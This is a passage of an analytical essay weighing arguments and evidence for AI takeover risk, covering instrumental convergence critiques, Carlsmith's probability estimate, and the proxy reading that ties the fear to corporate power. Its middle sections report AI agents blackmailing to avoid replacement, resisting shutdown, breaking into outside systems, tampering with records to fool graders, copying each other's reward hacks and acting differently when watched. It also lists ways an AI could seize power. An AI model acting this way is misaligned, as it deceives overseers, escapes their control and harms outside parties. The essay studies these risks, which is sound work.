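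Another challenge replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. In the small example, if Dreamland had ten states and the alternative still had three, the best state would be in Dreamland ten times out of thirteen. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever. If so, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. A defender will more likely answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. That seems correct, since an agent trying to cure a disease gains nothing from having ten ways to count sheep. But this answer depends on what the agent's goals are about, not on the number of states on each side.

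Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting reshuffled goals reveals little about any particular agent. Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to reshuffle those values, 18 make a crime the best option. This does not show that Thorstad was likely to become a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning do not assign values at random. Thorstad argues that AI training does not either. The comparison is a good objection to relying on the count alone, but it is less reassuring about AI, because we have long experience of how human upbringing turns out and very little of training machines more capable than ourselves.

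### Which kinds of power random goals favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also begins with randomly selected desires, but asks which of Bostrom's instrumental goals they support. Gallow finds that rational agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom predicted, towards keeping the desires they have. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that they lean towards keeping options open.

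None of this gives an agent a reason to overthrow humanity. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. According to Thorstad, Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a troubling sense without substantial assumptions about what it desires.

A defender of the argument could reply with one of Gallow's own results. An agent that prefers to leave less to chance has some reason to limit the influence of people who might intervene, because they are a source of uncertainty. But it could do so by persuading them or keeping its promises to them, which falls far short of taking over. A defender could also point out that developers do not pick an AI system's desires at random, so a weak tendency among random desires may be a poor guide to trained systems. That is fair, but it also removes the support that random desires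 were supposed to give the argument.

Even the claim that agents would tend to preserve their goals is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent does not act irrationally by abandoning its goal, because afterward it no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue. The obvious reply is that the agent still has the goal before the change, and can foresee that losing it would make the desired outcome less likely.

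Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the instrumental convergence claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, and finds at least an element of truth in it. But the claim may have little predictive value, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. A hospital and a shipping line of equal value, for instance, are useful for different things, so someone who doesn't know an agent's goals can't say which it would rather control.

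### From useful to catastrophic

In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad separates these claims and points out that the takeover argument needs an even stronger one, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

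Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power may not destroy its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about their people. An AI system might likewise want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. This is a good objection to the claim that AI would kill everyone, but a system could still take control and leave people alive.

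In reply to the point that most humans aren't especially power-hungry, Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but almost anyone would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque. People hold back partly because power is hard to get and their rivals are about as capable as they are. A far more capable AI system might gain power easily. Carlsmith accepts that ethics restrains people too, and Thorstad's bank robbery example isolates that restraint by removing the risk of getting caught. Much therefore depends on whether an AI system with flawed goals would still care enough about people to hold back.

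Thorstad thinks even a misaligned system would probably give enough weight to the harm of disempowering humans to avoid doing it. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires a much worse failure, in which a system gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or values something else so highly that the disempowerment hardly counts. In Russell's example, a superintelligence asked to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself in this role, and it refused to give anyone tumours and offered sensible moral reasons. An agent in a simple game may learn to hoard keys instead of opening chests, but Thorstad doubts that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake.

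Carlsmith anticipates this argument in his report. An advanced system will probably understand what people want, because understanding people makes it more capable. The difficulty is getting the system to pursue what people want for its own sake. A model that explains why it would be wrong to infect people has shown that it understands, and perhaps that it would refuse, but it has not shown what it would do with real laboratories and a strong incentive. Still, Thorstad is right that the known examples of learned goals going wrong fall far short of a willingness to sacrifice humanity.

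### Whether a takeover could succeed and last

Even a system that sought power might not get it. Carlsmith lists ways it could try, including hacking, earning or stealing money, running many copies of itself on rented computers, and persuading or paying people to help. Governments, banks and rival AI systems would be obstacles. Early failures might also prompt product recalls, new laws or international agreements. People have limited powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power, and ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning.

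Such corrections could fail if AI improved faster than people could react, or if careful companies lost business to reckless ones. A system with long-term goals might also wait years after its release before seeking power, giving people no early failures to learn from. Carlsmith considers whether people might end up sharing power with systems they could not remove. This arrangement might not last, since a system that had gained power against human wishes would probably have reason to gain more.

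Permanent loss of control would not be a catastrophe if the AI systems then created a wonderful future, though Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely. Carlsmith does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. Sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right choice, but people should make it deliberately and not have it forced on them.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them.

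| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan towards goals and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
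| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final figure is about 5 per cent. The two 40 per cent figures reflect real hope. Carlsmith thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The first row matters more as AI advances. A reader who now treats it as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other original figures, gets about 8 per cent.

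Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating as the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any single stage a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more stages tends to lower the final estimate. If each stage is given 80 per cent, multiplying six stages gives 26 per cent and multiplying twelve gives 7 per cent.

People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. If safe systems were much harder to build and companies were tempted to use dangerous ones, the later failures might be much more likely than they seem now. Someone who assigned 90 per cent to both the trillion-dollar damage and its growth into total disempowerment, and left the other rows unchanged, would get an overall probability of 16 per cent. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone with no strong incentive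 built a dangerous system out of curiosity.

Carlsmith discusses all three problems and treats the product as a lower bound. As a check, he also multiplies just three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again gets about 5 per cent. This is weak confirmation, since he chose both sets of numbers and tried to make them agree. Using fewer premises can also hide how many separate things have to happen. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. With a range that wide, the table is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling how worried they should be.

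### Amodei's doubts about the theory

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts the theoretical argument but still takes the danger seriously. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a version of the argument based on training. In this version, developers train a model on many kinds of task, such as writing apps and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with many of them, so the model learns a general tendency to seek power and carries it into the real world. Amodei objects that people mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. How models generalise from their training has repeatedly surprised even their developers.

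Amodei thinks the argument wrongly assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow, coherent goal. Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from the human writing they train on. Later training seems mostly to strengthen some of these rather than install a new goal. Developers can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the desired result alone. This makes it less likely to reason its way to seeking power.

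Amodei nevertheless defends a more moderate version of the worry. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of those behaviours will be persistent, coherent and destructive. A model might absorb the role of the rebellious machine from science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players, or it might simply have a power-hungry personality, as some people do. He also does not trust other AI systems to keep a dangerous one in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models could go wrong together.

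Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man in *On the Adolescence of Technology*. The accusation is partly fair if he meant to criticise everyone who makes the argument, because Carlsmith put the risk at 5 per cent and later at over 10, and Turner and colleagues warned that their theorems were not a proof about real AI. Amodei's criticism does apply to anyone who concludes from theory alone that disaster is inevitable.

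The moderate version avoids most of the objections from Gallow and Thorstad because it doesn't depend on what most possible goals would reward. It requires only that a small share of capable systems develop dangerous, lasting aims that their developers fail to catch. The size of that share depends on how models behave in practice, including when they have reason to think nobody is watching.

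## What tests and incidents show about goal-seeking in AI systems

Researchers study how AI systems pursue goals by staging tests that encourage misbehaviour and by examining real incidents. Before 2026, most of the evidence came from staged tests. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents gave researchers long records of real misbehaviour to study.

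### The blackmail tests of 2025

The best-known staged test is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave 16 models from several companies control of an e-mail account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Lynch and colleagues attributed such behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. They knew of no such case in real use.

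The test showed that a model could devise and carry out a harmful plan that no one had suggested, but not that the model had wanted to survive before the test began. Lynch and colleagues had written a story with a threat, a secret and few other options, and a model trained on human fiction might continue it in the obvious way.

One of the study's own results complicates the view that the model was merely playing a part. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A model playing a part would have little reason to behave better once it recognised that the scenario was fictional. But a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives its behaviour. Each run also started afresh, so the study cannot show whether any aim lasts from one task to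 the next.

### The dispute over shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, tested in 2025 whether models would let people switch them off. They gave 13 models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Several models resisted, and in the most extreme case one interfered with the shutdown in 97 per cent of runs.

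Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been asked to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but could not do both. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. This is good evidence that those models were not trying to keep running for its own sake.

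It is weaker evidence against the takeover account. A model that blocks a shutdown script to finish some maths problems is behaving much like Russell's coffee robot, which does not value its own survival either. But one clear sentence was enough to correct these models, whereas the takeover account is about systems that would keep resisting after people had made their wishes plain.

The philosophical paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes three claims. The first is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems will probably do so too, unless developers intervene substantially. The third is that some future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe. Palisade's results support the first claim, but the paper questions whether they are enough to support the third. It also says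 that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the research group Redwood Research.

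OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents tasks that were impossible to complete. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them anyway. OpenAI's own report supports this explanation. According to Fortune (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 per cent. Fortune describes the episode as an extended form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

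The takeover account predicts some of this. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, divided up the work and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, emphasise that swarms of agents coordinated to acquire resources, pressured one another and chose leaders. The incident is strong evidence that capable agents will seek access and allies when these help with a task, even if their developers did not intend it.

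It is much weaker evidence of a lasting goal of gaining power. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always said they tampered with their records to trick the automated scorer, never to deceive people. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. An agent pursuing only its own score or survival would not do that. Wijk and colleagues attribute this behavior partly to a general tendency to help peers. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, because the attack had revealed little about the scorer and many of the runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified.

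Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Anthropic identified recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

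To investigate the models' motives, Anthropic restarted them from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so it had largely been mistaken about what it was allowed to do. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a mistake does not fully explain its behaviour.

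Anthropic first described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were attacking simulated targets. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

Newer models do better but still misbehave often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in these tests about 30 per cent of the time. In the simulated incident, they did so only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated, which makes the lower figure hard to interpret.

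The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also tested Mythos 5, which used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

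### Cheating that spreads between agents

The message board at OpenAI raised the question of whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread in that incident, since agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A controlled experiment can separate the influence of other agents from an existing tendency.

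In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test.

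Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The label explains part of the effect. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives the next agent permission, and that even a rejected one shows it a method that works. Agents also cheated without seeing another agent do it. When Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 of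 68 cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but they worked better before a cheat had been accepted into the record. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied one that had already been accepted.

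None of this requires an agent to seek power, or anything beyond a pass mark. The results also suggest that cheating persisted mostly because of what was in the conversation, rather than because of a goal that the model brought to every task. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

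Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work. But the study shows that testing a model alone can miss how it behaves in a group.

### Wrong goals or accidents

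A system that fails because it pursues the wrong goal should fail in roughly the same way each time. One that fails by accident should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask which kind of failure to expect from more capable models. They run the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

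Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a café asks three AI agents to order 100 bags of coffee, and runs each of them four times.

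| Orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 120, 120, 120 | 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 80, 120, 80, 120 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 100, 120, 100, 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first agent behaves as though its goal were 120 bags. The second errs in no consistent direction, though it can still ruin the café's budget. The third tends to order too much and is also erratic.

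Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Even on a single question, attempts with longer reasoning were more erratic than shorter ones, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern.

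As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

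Error-incoherence is the share of the error that is random, so it can rise even as the total error falls. Suppose a better ordering agent reduces the total error from 200 to 20, with bias² falling from 100 to 2 and variance from 100 to 18. Both kinds of error have shrunk, but error-incoherence has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. A small consistent leaning could still do great harm if it were towards escaping human control.

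The measure also requires tasks with a known right answer, so most of them resemble exams. A model that answered science questions erratically might still pursue some other aim steadily. The result depends on what researchers count as an outcome. An agent that tried a different route each time would look erratic if they compared its routes, even if it always reached the same end.

The OpenAI incident doesn't fit the accident picture well, because hundreds of agents spent days working towards the same unwanted result. Hägele and colleagues allow for this. They believe the training objectives behind their tasks matched what people wanted, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate where the objective was wrong. One such objective is rewarding a passing score no matter how the model gets it. Their evidence, which comes from 2025 models, is a reason to doubt that long tasks automatically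 make AI systems coherent, but not to expect that badly chosen rewards will produce only harmless, inconsistent errors.

### How far evaluators can rule out hidden goals

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across contexts, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that undetected, severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low.

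METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

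If METR is right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve, even if their goals get no worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the underlying problem is that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

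People can also lose control of a system that has no hidden goal. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. The article attributes the delay to the failed shutdown and mentions no resistance by the model.

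OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the one involved. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. The company had already described a related problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The persistence that lets a model solve hard problems over a long period also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. In one such model, this persistence led to new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed.

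### Observations that would reveal a stable goal

After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the worst of them, The Decoder reported. Researchers can rarely identify a motive from a single transcript, because several motives can produce the same actions. They learn more by changing one thing at a time and running the agent again.

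An agent that manages a company's accounts might start copying files to an outside computer. If it is confused about what it may do, telling it plainly that it has no permission should stop it. If it is playing a role suggested by the prompt, it should not copy the files in a version of the task that offers the same opportunity but has no villain or threat. Summerfield and colleagues asked for comparisons of this kind.

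An agent that learned to copy files as a shortcut in training would do so in situations where copying had earned a high score, perhaps even when it no longer helped. Training that stopped rewarding the habit should gradually remove it. But learning a shortcut can also lead to broader misbehavior. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

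An agent with a stable goal would pursue it across all these changes. It would copy files during unrelated tasks and in new conversations, find another way when someone blocked the first, and continue even when this lowered its score or broke a clear instruction. Mythos 5 showed some of this persistence when it continued despite growing evidence that its target was real. But it was still trying to complete the exercise it had been given, and it stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. To support the takeover account's central claim, researchers would need to find an agent that repeatedly sacrificed its assigned task, in different settings, for an outcome nobody had asked for.

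Finding no goal-seeking in tests would be only partly reassuring, because a model that recognised the tests could behave well in all of them. Researchers therefore also need to compare how a model behaves when it has good reason to think it is being watched with how it behaves when it has good reason to think it isn't. Anthropic tried a small version of this by asking Mythos 5 afterwards whether its actions might have harmed anyone. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

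## Whether fear of an AI takeover is really fear of companies and concentrated power

Many critics think the takeover account is mistaken regardless of how AI agents behave in tests and incidents, because it is really about companies, with a machine standing in for them. This is the proxy reading, and people who hold it may be making any of three claims.

In the psychological version, the fear comes from people's experience of ruthless firms, which leads them to imagine ruthless machines. In the substitution version, everything true in the fear can be restated in terms of incentives and owners, so talk of what machines want adds nothing. In the strategic version, talk of a takeover benefits the companies that build AI. Each claim could be true while the others were false. For instance, an engineer's fear of machines might be sincere and still help their employer raise money.

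### Chiang's explanation of the fear

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known psychological version of this argument in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He starts with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the Earth in strawberry fields and wipes out humanity as a side effect. Chiang says technology companies already behave this way, pursuing a goal single-mindedly and destroying every competitor. He argues that a superintelligence could just as well spend all its time proving theorems, but technologists picture a monopolist because they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

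Chiang also argues that the strawberry picker, though able to outwit humanity, lacks the insight to question whether its plan is a good idea, which almost any adult would do. He thinks corporations lack this insight too, because capitalism rewards the people in charge for replacing their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides.

Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will reply that the machine could ask the question and answer yes, since more strawberries are better by its own standard. Chiang's comparison with firms supports this reply, because if a company staffed by people with ordinary consciences can pursue a harmful goal for years, a system can contain a good deal of moral understanding without acting on it.

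The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in 2018 on his blog Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agrees that companies and superintelligent machines would be alike in some ways, since both relentlessly pursue a goal that leaves out most of what people value. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Alexander denies that the likeness is evidence against a danger from machines, since fusion power plants would also resemble stars in many ways and nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible.

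If anything, the likeness between companies and AI makes the danger easier to believe in, because firms are already powerful systems that ignore much of what their members care about. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist's reply to Chiang, argues that if technologists fear AI only because they exaggerate corporate power, the natural next step is to show that firms are less powerful than they think. Chiang instead argues at length that firms really are that powerful.

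Alexander also disputes Chiang's account of where the fear came from, arguing that the modern argument came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later. He is right that Silicon Valley did not invent the fear, but the fear has been connected with industry from the start. Butler wrote in the age of steam, and Wiener's warning involved a bottle factory. Chiang may therefore be partly right about what gave people the idea, although he was wrong to tie it so closely to Silicon Valley.

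### Markets and bureaucracies as older monsters

In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) discuss a popular internet drawing that shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, behind a friendly human mask. Lovecraft's shoggoths were artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older systems of a similar kind to language models.

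*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) compares AI systems to markets and bureaucracies, which condense far more knowledge than any one person could hold. A carmaker doesn't need to know how miners extract the lithium in its batteries, only what the batteries cost. This lets millions of strangers cooperate, but to someone who loses a job because of a distant change in prices, the system is vast, hard to understand and indifferent. According to Shalizi, the "Singularity" that technologists expect began two centuries ago with the industrial revolution. Farrell concludes that AI systems will not rise up and overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have.

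By Farrell and Shalizi's own account, markets and bureaucracies displaced older ways of life without intending anything. A system can therefore displace people without intentions, so it is little comfort that AI may lack them. This supports the view that people will gradually lose influence. It does little to weaken the takeover account, which doesn't require a machine that resents its makers.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi take a harder line, calling it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare them with libraries, languages and markets. Like a price or a census category, a language model summarises something too complex for anyone to grasp whole, and such simplifications can move money and power. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have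 to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the blend at the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to mobilise against a system that looked purely technical.

An employer that ranks job applicants with AI could shift advantages just as quietly, which is worrying even if machines never rebel. But the charge of a category error applies better to a language model answering questions than to an agent with tools and a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 spent days pursuing a result their developer did not want. It may be useful to study them as a social technology, but Hugging Face's defenders also needed to know what the agents were trying to do.

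### Rewriting the fear in terms of incentives

The kottke.org blog post *Ted Chiang* quotes a 2021 interview in which Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income, because most of their worries are about companies using technology to cut costs and lay people off. People could then judge technology on its merits, he thought, though he did not claim that all of it would be harmless.

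The Danish example applies well to unemployment but less well to an agent that ignores instructions, because a generous welfare state doesn't make the agent easier to switch off.

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog in August 2026, sorts the two kinds of worry. It counts mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks as problems of the technology. It counts who pays for AI's energy, and whether AI companies take publishers' work and income, as problems of incentives. An AI assistant might give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice might use the same software to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Some problems are of both kinds. Models' flattery of their users is a technical fault, but it persists partly because companies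 choose to train models that please people.

Schneier quotes Chiang approvingly and wants higher taxes on AI profits and stronger antitrust enforcement. But the sorting of AI problems doesn't support treating fear of an AI takeover as entirely a fear of companies and concentrated power. It counts staying within guardrails as a technological matter, and an agent that resisted shutdown would belong in the same category.

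One way to test the substitution version is to rewrite a sentence from the takeover account and see whether it still leads to the same predictions. "The AI wants to stay on" might become "The company makes money while the AI is on, so it keeps the AI on." Either sentence could explain why a system is running today, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

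| What changes | If the company's profit keeps the AI on | If the agent itself is disposed to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator orders it off | The company complies, appeals or lobbies | The agent may interfere whatever the company does |
| The owner wants it off | It goes off | It may resist |
| A public body takes it over | There is less pressure to keep it on | The agent behaves as before |
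| The law fines owners who don't stop it | The owner stops it | The owner tries to stop it and may fail |

The evidence so far does not clearly show whether the danger comes from machines seeking control or from companies concentrating power. The models that resisted shutdown in Palisade's tests were not making money for anyone. But the ones that Rajamanoharan and Nanda retested complied when given clearer instructions, so their disposition to stay on was not firm. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, there were no reports that the model resisted, which fits the explanation based on companies.

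The attack on Hugging Face is harder to restate in terms of profit, because OpenAI gained nothing from it. If a defender of the substitution version replies that the incentive was OpenAI's reward to its agents for passing a test, then "incentive" means a score that shapes a program's behaviour, not a company's profit. A ministry or a charity that trained agents the same way could get the same result. Schneier points out that Swiss public institutions built the language model Apertus as a public good. That is a good reason to expect it to serve different people, but not to expect an agent built on it to behave better when someone gives it an impossible task.

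An account of AI risk based on companies' incentives can explain why people build dangerous systems and keep them running, but it leaves out what such a system might do against its owners' wishes. Incentives explain why a company might release an agent too early, ignore a warning or fight a recall. The takeover account needs these explanations too, and Carlsmith made strong incentives to build such systems one of his premises.

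### What restrains a firm and what restrains an agent

Chiang acknowledges that corporations "don't operate autonomously". They need people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, describes how OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave together, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. The board members resigned and Altman returned. O'Sullivan sees this as proof that profit mattered more than saving humanity. It also shows that a board has little power over a company if the staff won't work for it.

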